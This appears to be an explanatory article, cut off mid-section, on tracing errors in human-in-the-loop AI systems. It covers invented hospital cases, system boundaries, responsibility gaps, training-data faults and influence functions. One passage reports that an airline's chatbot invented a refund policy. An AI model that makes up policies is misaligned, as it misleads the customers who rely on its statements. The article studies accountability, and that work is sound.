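# Attributing errors in human-in-the-loop AI systems: training data, input data, user error and misread outputs

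## One wrong decision and four places where it can start

Error attribution means finding out why a decision went wrong and who should answer for it. This is harder when a person decides with the help of an AI model. In a human-in-the-loop system, a model produces an output, and a person reviews it, uses it or can override it before or while it takes effect. Doctors use such systems to score a patient's risk, and judges in several American states use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because the model and people both shape the outcome, a wrong decision can start in the model's training data, in the input data for that case, in how someone operated the model, or in how someone read its output.

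An invented hospital case has room for all four.

### A patient sent home

A hospital uses a model to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model was trained on several years of records, which list each patient's age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood results, and whether the patient died. A 61-year-old woman who has asthma comes in with pneumonia. A nurse enters the patient's readings, the screen shows "low risk", and the doctor sends her home. She dies two days later. The wrong decision under investigation is the discharge.

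The error can start in the training data. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia had done well at this hospital because doctors knew the danger and moved them straight to intensive care. The model picks up patterns but not the reasons for them, so it learned that asthma goes with a lower chance of dying. This part of the story is real. A 2017 conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes a pneumonia project in which the researchers planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, so a model with this pattern might have kept asthmatics out of hospital. The team never deployed its neural network, although it was accurate on test data. Richard Caruana of Microsoft told NCMJ, a North Carolina medical journal, that every model trained on medical data has picked up half a dozen such patterns, which are true in the data but wrong for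 the intended use.

Now suppose the training data were sound, but the nurse typed the woman's blood oxygen as 98 per cent when it was 88. Alternatively, the sensor on her finger was loose, or the records software fetched the blood results of another patient with the same surname. In all three examples, the model scores its input correctly, but the input describes someone healthier than the woman. This is an input fault, a defect in the data that the finished model receives in a particular case.

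Suppose instead that every number was right. On a busy night, the doctor may have run the model before the blood results arrived, although the manufacturer meant it to be run afterwards. She may have clicked past a warning that the result was provisional. Or she may have understood the score and seen that the patient was struggling to breathe, but followed the score anyway. This last error is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. All three are use errors, meaning acts or omissions by the operator that lead to a result the designer did not intend. The term rightly leaves open whether the operator is to blame, because people get used to clicking past a warning that appears for every other patient.

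The error can also start with how the doctor reads the output. In this software "low risk" has an exact meaning: of past patients with similar readings, fewer than two in a hundred died within thirty days. Most of those patients were in hospital at the time. The doctor believed the words meant "safe to go home", so she misread a prediction as a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attaches a different question to each: whether the prediction was accurate and fair, whether the recommendation rested on proper grounds, whether the person who adopted it used judgement or acted on reflex, and whether whoever carried it out had the authority to do so and anyone can undo it. Nobody in the hospital had issued a recommendation. The doctor supplied it herself, between seeing the score and signing the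 discharge.

The asthma pattern and the misreading can also be hard to tell apart. The records contained no false entries, and the low figure was correct for asthmatics who had received intensive care. A doctor who read it as "low risk if we treat her as we usually treat such patients" would have admitted her. Two investigators who agree on every event could therefore trace the death to different causes, one to records that left out the treatment and the other to a doctor who misunderstood the number.

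### Recording the place and the person

The mistyped oxygen reading is similarly hard to classify. It is both an input fault, because it entered the chain as input data, and the act of the operator who typed it. An investigator who has to choose one description loses the information in the other. The rule for borderline cases is to record separately where the fault entered the chain and which person or organisation put it there, by act or omission.

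| What happened | Place | Person or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Records leave out the intensive care that asthmatics received | Training data | The team that chose and prepared the records |
| 98 typed for 88 | Input data | The nurse, as operator |
| Loose sensor gives a false reading | Input data | Whoever fitted or maintains the sensor |
| Model run before the blood results arrive | Operation | The doctor, as operator |
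| "Low risk" taken to mean "safe at home" | Reading of the output | The doctor, as reader, and perhaps whoever worded the screen |
| Software accepts any oxygen value without a check | Design of the model and its software | The manufacturer's engineers |
| A model that predicts deaths used to decide who needs a bed | Choice to deploy | The hospital's management |

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 article on safety in health-care AI, proposes incident reports that would list the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response and the action that followed as separate entries, along with the product's version and intended use. It proposes this because studies of products already on the market often cannot isolate what the AI component contributed. The list separates the places where an error can start, but a further entry is needed to record who acted at each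 one.

Where the error starts also depends on what counts as the system. The nurse's typing error started outside the system if the system is only the software, but inside it if the system is the emergency department, including its staff and screens. The manufacturer will prefer the first description, and a lawyer for the nurse may well prefer the second.

The last two rows of the table lie outside the four sources, and an investigation that looked only at data and users would miss them. A model trained on good data can still be badly designed, or evaluated with a test that measured the wrong thing. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from an American surgeons' society, gives the example of a vision system that identifies events in an operation with 98 per cent accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind surgical smoke. Chanda and Banerjee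 (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, sorted such causes into 28 factors, according to whether the problem was in a system's input, processing or output and whether someone had done the wrong thing or failed to do the right thing. They warn that one failure can have several causes and that one problem can surface at different stages. For example, bad data that nobody checks on entry may show up later as bad processing, and later still as a bad output. Their "input" covers both the examples used in training and the data received in live use. For attribution it is better to separate the two, since different people usually handle them, often years apart.

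One of their cases shows how a deployment decision can contribute to an accident. In Las Vegas, a driverless shuttle bus stopped for a delivery truck that was reversing across its path, but it stopped too close and did not sound its horn, and the truck's wheel clipped it. Police fined the truck driver on the spot. The driver had assumed that someone could stop the shuttle if necessary. Investigators later found that the human in the loop, an attendant on board, could not move the shuttle or sound the horn because the operating company's policy kept the manual controller locked in a storage compartment during rides.

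Some faults can be located in a system but seem to be no person's responsibility, as when a company explains that its system acted "autonomously". Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that this explanation stops the inquiry too early, because people designed the training process, set the permissions and authorised the deployment. On that view, the right-hand column of the table always has an entry, even if it takes work to find.

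### Causing, answering and paying

Filling in that column does not settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has at least three senses. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, accountability means having to answer for it, and liability means being legally required to pay for it.

In the version with the mistyped reading, the nurse and the doctor who relied on the number both contributed causally. The medical director, who was at home that evening and had never heard of the patient, may have to answer to the family and the health inspectors. If a court awards compensation, the hospital may have to pay it as the employer. The nurse, the director and the hospital are each "responsible" in one of the three senses.

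The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what happened, and the forum may ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on this to argue that any accountability scheme must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It also notes that the accountable party need not have caused the harm. A society may choose people for their ability to pay, their ability to explain or their position in a hierarchy, as it chose the medical director.

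Writing about hospitals often fails to separate these matters. A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, lists four things that people confuse: legal liability, the treating clinician's duties, the hospital's duty to oversee what it buys, and the vendor's obligations. It cites a setting where radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, yet it remained unclear who was responsible for twelve that went undiagnosed. The literature usually holds the clinician responsible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review from 2026, found thirteen papers that converge on this answer, and two that describe a tension because the clinician keeps the responsibility while vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow gain influence over the decision. A British doctor raised the same worry in an interview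 for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025). The doctor's signature authorises the treatment, and the doctor wanted to know how much of the blame the developers would share if the software had given bad advice. Naming the clinician lets everybody know whom to ask, but it settles accountability by convention and doesn't establish what caused the wrong decision.

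### Many hands, and a possible gap

Two older arguments explain why the doctor's question has no easy answer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the first, the problem of many hands, in a 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society, and revisits it in the paper she co-wrote with Cooper and colleagues. When many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible and immediate causes often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. No one person makes all the decisions in the organisations that produce software. Within them, separate groups write different parts of a program and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may itself cause the error.

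The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Any one person's mistake might not have been fatal without the other contributing events.

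Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group frames the task and gathers the data, another picks the type of model, another trains dozens of versions and keeps the one that scores best, and another monitors it in use. Many builders start from a model that a large company has already trained, which also took many people to make. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through this process as a technical challenge that people can meet. In their account, the many-hands problem is to find the responsible people among the many who took part.

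The other argument is more radical: there may be no one responsible for an error. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people cannot justly be held responsible for what they could not control. The operating manual of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, which gives the operator control. The operator is therefore responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This rule fails for learning machines. The programmer does not write the rules by which a neural network works and cannot read them off afterwards, and the operator cannot predict what it will do. On this argument, nobody has control, so holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

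One of Matthias's examples is close to the hospital case, a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and sometimes reports cancer in a healthy person. He dismissed in a footnote the idea that a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the machine was meant for remote places without an expert, and nobody would need it where there was one. Hospitals now use such systems alongside their specialists. But his broader point, that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, still applies. The doctor in the emergency department cannot recompute a risk drawn from thousands of records. She can look at the patient, which gives her some control, but how much is a factual question whose answer varies from case to case.

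In *AI and Responsibility*, a 2024 reply, Kiener argues that the problem is an abundance of responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person for reasons. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. The person need not be at fault. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver did nothing wrong but still owes the parents an account of what happened. Similarly, Kiener holds that everyone who develops or uses a medical AI has an obligation to guard against misdiagnosis in the way that fits their role. Engineers must build in safeguards, testers must try unusual cases, and users must stay alert. When a patient comes to harm, many of these people are therefore answerable at once. Nobody can call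 them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Critics can object that answering for a decision is a weak form of responsibility, and that the gap was always about blame. Matthias's definition gives both sides some support, since he counted a person as responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or if she is a fit target for resentment, censure or praise. Kiener has a good case that there is no gap in the first sense. On the second, he leaves it to critics to show what blame would add once people reliably answer for their part, though he accepts that blame may follow where the answers reveal a fault. He also suggests that those who bear more of the responsibility could be asked first. That would make the choice of whom to ask less arbitrary, but only if the person choosing already knows how much the records, the typed number, the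 early run and the misread score each contributed to the discharge.

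## How the system boundary separates internal faults from external ones

Engineers who design dependable computers trace a wrong result to its cause with a vocabulary that depends on where one system ends and the next begins. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard version. It defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, from a single logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators. Those other things, including people and the physical world, are the system's environment, and the system boundary is the line between the system and its environment. A system's function is what its designers intend it to do, and its service is what it does as perceived by its users, who may be people or other machines.

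### From fault to failure

An invented example shows how the remaining terms fit together. A nurse weighs a patient on a scale that reads 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. She types 154 into software that expects kilograms and uses an AI model to recommend a dose of a blood thinner. The model also uses age and kidney function, but the dose rises in proportion to weight, so it recommends 154 milligrams instead of the correct 70. A doctor approves the dose and the patient bleeds.

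Typing the weight in pounds is the fault, the judged cause of what went wrong. The stored weight of 154 kilograms is the error, the wrong state that the fault produced inside the system. The recommendation of 154 milligrams is the failure, because the service departs from its function. Errors often don't lead to failure. This one would not have if a colleague had corrected the weight before anyone asked for a dose. Faults can also lie dormant. The software may have lacked a check on weights since its first release, but this led to no error until someone typed pounds.

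When one system fails, its failure is a fault for the system that receives its output. The software's wrong recommendation is an external fault in the doctor's reasoning, and if she signs it, her prescription is an external fault for the pharmacy. Likewise, a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. Each component is itself a system with parts, so an investigator can keep examining smaller parts until further detail is no longer of interest. Whether an event is a fault or a failure therefore depends on which system the investigator is examining.

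Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the words differently, following an international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the trace it leaves in the software. This swaps the first two terms, so "error" may refer to the nurse's typing in one accident report and to the wrong weight stored in the software in another.

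The 2004 taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, such as when they arise and whether anyone meant harm. Avizienis and colleagues judged 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. For AI, the most useful distinction is between development faults and interaction faults. Development faults enter while people build or maintain a system, so they include faults introduced by retraining a model two years after its release. Interaction faults enter during use, from the people, machines and physical conditions around the system. The pneumonia model treated asthma as protective because of a development fault, while the typed weight is an interaction fault. The taxonomy classes every interaction fault as external, which fits better when the system is a computer than when it is a hospital.

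### Why "the user did it" rarely ends an inquiry

An external fault usually cannot do harm without a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that makes the harm possible. A hacker's script works because the program fails to check the length of its input, and radiation can upset a chip because the chip lacks shielding. The dosing software has a similar vulnerability because it accepts 154 without displaying a unit or comparing the number with the 71 kilograms that the hospital recorded in March.

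Avizienis and colleagues first say that a prior vulnerability is "necessary" for an external fault to cause harm, and later that external faults "usually" need one. The stronger version is close to true by definition, because one can attribute any harm to the absence of whatever would have prevented it. In that sense, a hospital destroyed by an earthquake was vulnerable to earthquakes. The weaker version is more useful because it leaves open whether anyone should have provided the protection.

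An investigator who finds that the nurse typed the wrong number therefore also needs to ask why the system accepted it. The designers may have overlooked the risk, or they may have chosen to leave out a protection, as designers sometimes do to save money or make a product easier to use. Asking nurses to confirm every weight, for example, would slow down a busy ward. The nurse's act is still a fault with its own explanation, so the investigator has at least two faults to explain and often two organisations to question.

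The nurse's act also has causes. *A Classification of Faults Covering the Human-Computer Interaction Loop* extends the 2004 taxonomy to the operator. It treats the operator as a system that can fail to deliver its service, and examines which faults lead to that failure. The paper points out that people attribute 79 per cent of fatal aviation accidents to "human error", but that little research separates the origins of such errors. The nurse's error could have come from the scale that showed pounds, or from a previous job in a hospital whose software used pounds.

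An experiment with AI agents gives some idea of how much the protections around a model matter. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling outside tools, such as a unit converter or a database. If a tool fails, the fault is external to the agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that garbled some results, replaced others with error messages, and delayed or dropped the rest. They matched the mix of faults to failures that developers had reported in public software projects. Across 25 tasks, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten.

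The researchers ran two models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three software frameworks. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but the frameworks differed in how well they tolerated the faults. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence that error handling in the surrounding software matters more than model size. Two models are too few to settle the point, but if it holds, an investigator who examined only the model would miss the vulnerability.

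### One keystroke under three boundaries

Whether the nurse's keystroke is an internal or an external fault depends on which system is under investigation.

Suppose the system is the model alone. Everything else, including the input screen, belongs to its environment, so the typed weight is an external fault. The model received a weight of 154 kilograms and returned the right dose for that weight. If its specification requires nothing more, the model did not fail. An investigator working for the team that trained it could stop there and refer the family to the hospital.

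A wider boundary takes in the whole product that the hospital bought, including its screen, checks and warnings. The nurse is still outside, and her keystroke is still an external fault. But the product's function is to recommend a suitable dose, and it failed to do so. The "Weight" box showed no unit, and the software did not compare the entry with earlier records. These are internal faults, and the manufacturer is responsible for them. A simple upper limit would not have caught the error, because a weight of 154 kilograms is unusual but possible. The software would have needed to check the entry against the patient's height or last recorded weight.

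The patient has little reason to care about either boundary, since she went to a hospital and not to a piece of software. If the system is the hospital, with its staff, scales and programs, the nurse is one of its components and her keystroke is an internal fault, although she did exactly the same thing. The hospital has to answer for that fault and for others within this boundary, such as scales that show pounds on a ward whose software expects kilograms, or the lack of a second check before staff give a dangerous drug.

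| System boundary | The typed 154 | What let it do harm | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | External fault | Nothing, if the model's only task is to convert a weight into a dose | The nurse and the hospital |
| The product with its interface | External fault | No unit on the screen and no comparison with earlier weights | The manufacturer, for the missing protections |
| The hospital with its staff | Internal fault | Scales in pounds, software in kilograms and no second check | The hospital's management |

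The definitions in the 2004 taxonomy allow the widest boundary, because they are meant to cover systems that include people and organisations. Its list of fault classes fits that boundary less well, since it places whatever goes wrong when a person operates the system outside the system. The taxonomy makes a similar change of boundary when it discusses repair. A technician who mends a computer is an external agent, but in a larger system that includes the technician, the repair is one way the system tolerates faults.

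### How people fix a boundary in practice

By the time something goes wrong, the parties have usually defined part of the system boundary in a specification, a statement of intended purpose, a description of operating conditions or an interface contract.

A specification describes the system's function and therefore what counts as a failure. If it requires only that the model return the right dose for the weight supplied, the model met it. If it also requires the model to reject weights that conflict with the patient's record, the model failed. This works only when the parties agree on the specification. *System Dependability* points out that all the technical methods for making software dependable assume this agreement, and that software serving many kinds of user across a large organisation still commonly disappoints them. Learned models add a difficulty because, as Khlaaf puts it, their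 design determines how they learn but not what they learn. The specification can also be at fault. Avizienis and colleagues accept that a system may meet its specification in full and still fail, and that people may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

A system's intended purpose helps determine whether a fault is internal or external. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests asking whether the user means to use an AI system's output as its designer intended. If the hospital had used software meant for adults to set a child's dose, the manufacturer would have had good grounds to call the fault external. The boundary is hardest to draw for general-purpose models, which people use for almost anything. Khlaaf argues that each intended use needs its own risk assessment, just as aviation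 regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for vehicles in general.

Operating conditions narrow the purpose further. Developers of driverless cars describe an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which they designed the car to work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Khlaaf would extend the idea to all AI systems and include the people involved and their roles. Larwood and colleagues warn that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached the edge of its domain, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to validate such a domain. An operator may therefore use a system outside its domain without any sign that she is doing so.

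An interface contract sets out what one system hands to another, including its format, unit and timing. In the weight example, the contract was missing or incomplete. The number 154 was valid on both sides but meant different things. The 2004 taxonomy defines trust as accepted dependence, and one measure of a system's trust in another is its lack of any means of coping with the other's failures. By this definition, software that doesn't check weights trusts whoever types them. Such trust can be "unthinking", in the taxonomy's word, and perhaps nobody at the manufacturer ever decided on it.

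### Responsibility without control

Even when all these lines are clear, they may not show who can explain a decision afterwards. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes them, from the accountability boundary, which surrounds whoever controls the evidence, review, approval and records that make an output defensible. The law, a contract or a profession may hold someone else formally responsible.

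Their example is a company that sells AI for auditing accounts. Its customers reach it through a general-purpose AI assistant made by another firm. The assistant collects the client's request, chooses which documents to send, presents the conclusion and records that the client accepted it. If the conclusion is wrong, the audit company may take the blame. But it no longer controls the record of what the client asked or which evidence the assistant left out, so it may be unable to show that the fault came from outside.

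The same could happen with the blood thinner. Suppose the nurse dictates the weight to an assistant, which passes 154 to the dosing software and keeps the only recording of what she said. The manufacturer of the dosing software then cannot establish whether she said "pounds". Staff might also tell the assistant to convert weights from certain wards. Nobody owns such informal rules, tests them or tracks their versions, and Hydari and Muzaffar call the burden that builds up "rule debt". Their paper is theoretical, with illustrations, and includes no measurements of how often this occurs. They do point out that when a screen moves from one company to another, the evidence may move with it, which a technical diagram can miss.

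An incident can also have no owner when two teams have each done what they promised. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes a case in which one team runs a model and another team's software uses its outputs. The first team updates the model, and individual outputs vary more even though the average stays the same. Because the data format has not changed, nobody sends a notice, and the second team's software begins to fail occasionally. When the second team complains, the first team finds its outputs within the agreed limits, while the second team sees an input it did not produce, so neither owns the incident.

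Iyer's real-world parallel is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments. It treated people's average income over a period as what they had earned in each fortnight, which led to about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Iyer acknowledges that the estimate came from simple arithmetic, not a learned model. The fault still lay in the handover, where a reasonable average was taken as a fact about a particular fortnight.

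Iyer proposes that the two teams jointly name an owner for the boundary itself, who would monitor what crosses it and have authority to coordinate a correction on both sides. In Iyer's model of how teams detect and handle failures, assigning owners to this boundary and two other neglected areas removed all five of the worst-covered cases. That result follows from the model's assumption that these areas have no such owners today. A panel of three engineering managers recognised the problems described, which gives the assumption some support but is little evidence of how common the gap is.

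### Drawing the line to suit oneself

If responsibility for an error depends on where the system boundary is drawn, whoever draws it has a reason to draw it narrowly. Air Canada tried this after its website chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. A more common and less direct method is to put a person at the edge of the system and call that person its safeguard. Khlaaf observes that developers have used the "human in the loop" to shift accountability, often without specifying what the person is supposed to do.

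Caseworkers at a Dutch city's welfare office use a program called Avola, which applies the written rules on benefits and does not learn from data. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola only supports decisions and the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked six people to correct and extend a map of the system. One of them, a legal adviser from a civil-society group, noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, or reluctant to depart from Avola's advice when they have to justify doing so in a report that quality-control staff will check. Under those conditions, they may seldom be free to overrule Avola, even though they formally have the final say.

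People who have nothing to hide also draw the system's boundary in different places. Each group that added to the map drew the part of the system it dealt with. Civil-society staff added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission the program and receive its risk assessments. The ombudsman's staff, who mediate between citizens and the city, added the least and remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

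Specialists in systems safety go further and doubt that searching for the faulty part is the right way to understand accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, which de Troya and colleagues apply to Avola, treats an accident as a failure of control. At each level, from software to caseworker to city council, someone or something issues instructions and receives feedback. An accident can follow when an instruction is wrong or late, or when the feedback never arrives. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which deals with AI that supports plant operators, likewise attributes hazards to unsafe interactions between subsystems.

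The weight example supports them. The scale gave a correct reading, the nurse copied it correctly, the software stored what she typed, and the model calculated the right dose for that number. An inspector who tested each part separately might have passed them all. Khlaaf criticizes methods that engineers borrow from hardware safety because they list the ways each component can break and so overlook failures that arise from the system as a whole.

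Larwood and colleagues link possible failures to the exchanges between people and machines. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot understand it in the time available. She may learn to ignore the system, or may follow its recommendations without understanding them. The analyst traces the problem forward to both outcomes and back to possible causes, such as data from the edge of the system's operating conditions or an output that changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

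De Troya and colleagues examine errors in Avola by widening the system boundary step by step. In a hypothetical case, a citizen's records are out of date and Avola wrongly finds her ineligible. The caseworker approves the result, perhaps because a program that "implements the law" seems incapable of error. The citizen complains, and the office treats her complaint as a single case. The real documents show that the city did not track error rates and, in its assessment, dismissed errors as too marginal to quantify. A pattern of mistakes could therefore go unnoticed, and the developer would have no reason to correct the program. An investigator who looked only as far as the caseworker would have missed most of this. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues made a related criticism of research on fair algorithms. They described a "framing trap" in which researchers analyse a model and its data but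 leave out the people and institutions that act on its output.

The critics are right that a narrow boundary hides causes, but they need boundaries too. De Troya and colleagues, for example, did not involve Avola's developers because their main interest was the register. Ladkin, writing on the analysis of air accidents, points out that the division of a system into components "is not a given", but he also shows why the search for a faulty part can still be worthwhile. Investigators attributed a sudden reversal of a Boeing 737's rudder to a jammed valve. Although people in the industry disputed the evidence, the inquiry exposed weaknesses in the rudder controls that led to a redesign. Even when a failure is attributed to an interaction, somebody still has to answer for it, for example at an inquest, and change the procedures involved.

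### Declaring boundaries before use

The best protection against a self-serving boundary is to declare it before anyone uses the system. A manufacturer that has already said its product includes the input screen cannot easily claim, after a patient is harmed, that the product is only the model. The declaration would list what the system includes, which inputs and units it expects, the conditions it was built for, and who is responsible for each handover.

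An early declaration can still be unfair. A manufacturer could write "weights in kilograms only" on page 90 of a manual and disclaim responsibility for weights in any other unit. Both sides therefore need to help write the declaration, since each has knowledge that the other lacks. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes this case for office software, where the company that supplies a model cannot reliably know which outside partners a customer has approved, or who may grant an exception to its rules. Similarly, the manufacturer of the dosing software does not know which wards' scales show pounds. The hospital knows or can find out, but only the manufacturer can add a unit to the screen.

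One boundary is rarely enough. Engineers who want to improve the model need to know how it behaves on the inputs it receives, the manufacturer needs to know what happens at the screen, and the hospital needs to know what happens on the ward. A useful finding about the typed weight would state that the fault was external to the product, internal to the hospital, and harmful because of a missing unit for which the manufacturer is responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that, for AI systems that write software, investigators record the boundary at which a fault entered as well as the stage of the work. They can do so only if the system has recorded who acted, on what input and with what authority.

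Declarations will not cover everything. Randell (2008), who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, considers it normally impractical to list a system's possible failures beforehand. He relies instead on a "judgemental system", a person or body that decides whether a failure has occurred. In a later exchange quoted in Morgan's *Program Specification* (2020), he adds that different judges may disagree, and that others may judge them in turn. A coroner could find that the hospital failed while a regulator finds that the dosing model worked as specified, and these findings would conflict only if both were about the same system.

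## Faults that come from training data

A training-data fault is a defect in the examples or labels from which a model learned. The fault is in the model before anyone uses it, so it counts as internal whether the system is defined as the model alone, the product or the whole hospital. The people who caused it may be far away, such as a clerk who entered a diagnosis code in a billing system in another state ten years earlier, without knowing that a model would learn from it.

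A fault in the training data changes the rule that the model applies to every patient, whereas a mistyped body weight affects only one. Most patients never notice a training-data fault, because a slightly wrong score usually leads to the same decision as the right one. The fault does harm when it moves a patient's score across a cut-off and so changes the decision.

### How a bad record reaches a patient

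The simplest fault in training data is a wrong label. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as whether a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose ten of every hundred past patients with certain readings had sepsis, but the hospital's coders recorded only six. The model learns a risk of 6 per cent. If the software alerts staff at 8 per cent, the next patient with those readings gets no alert, although correct labels would have produced one. The learned risk is too low because the errors all run in one direction. If the coders had missed four cases but also recorded sepsis in four patients in the group who did not have it, the model would still have learned 10 per cent.

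*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces many wrong labels to data that developers scrape from the web and have labelled by rules of thumb or by untrained crowd workers, on budgets too small to pay for checking. In medicine, wrong labels often come from the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* warns that such codes misclassify cases, and describes a model whose developers instead had a team of specialists confirm each case of sepsis as it happened.

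A model can also make errors because its training data leaves out a group of people, even if every label is correct. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, is high in most patients on dialysis. In data from a hospital without a dialysis unit, high creatinine appears mainly in people whose kidneys were suddenly failing, sometimes because of sepsis. A model trained on that data may therefore give a stable dialysis patient an alarming score, and a doctor may start antibiotics that the patient does not need.

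Records that were correct when they were made can become outdated when treatments improve, laboratories change their tests, or doctors redefine a disease. A model trained on deaths from before a new drug arrived will overstate the danger to a patient who will receive that drug. A surgeon who compares that inflated estimate with the risk of an operation may operate when the drug would have been safer.

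The last kind of fault is the hardest to see in the data. Developers often want to predict something that nobody recorded, so they train the model to predict a recorded quantity that seems close to it.

### Health spending in place of health need

The best-known example comes from a study of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses and easier appointments. This help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records don't measure need, so the developers had the software predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year.

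*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups and did not use race as an input. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient could therefore miss the cut-off while an equally ill White patient with larger bills passed it.

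The researchers then tested whether the choice of label caused the bias by training new models on the same inputs and changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those in the top 3 per cent of risk scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost removed 84 per cent of the bias, measured by the extra illnesses that Black patients had at the same score.

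A count of diagnosed illnesses is itself an imperfect measure, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. So the researchers also compared readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which showed the same pattern. Their evidence is unusually strong because they replaced the suspected cause and the result changed. An auditor who checked each entry against the original bill would have found no errors, because the hospital had spent those amounts.

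### Tracing an output to its training examples

When the suspected cause is a particular set of records, the ideal test is to retrain the model in the same way without them and run the patient's data through the new model. If the wrong output disappears, it depended on those records. To test every record separately, an investigator would have to retrain the model once per record, which would take too much computation for a large model.

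Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the formula like this:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, and $z'$ is the case under investigation, paired with the output that needs explaining. The model's trained parameters are $\theta^*$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts an example, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The raised $\top$ means that the two lists on either side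 are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added to give a single number.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. During training, each example pulls the parameters towards values that reduce its own loss. The right-hand gradient describes the pull that would disappear if $z$ were removed. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ estimates how far the parameters would then move, which is further in directions that the other examples constrain less. The left-hand gradient converts that movement into a change in the loss on $z'$. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in that loss.

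Suppose the model wrongly rated a patient "low risk". The investigator enters that patient with the label "low risk" as $z'$ and scores every training record. A large positive score means the model would have been less likely to rate the patient "low risk" without that record.

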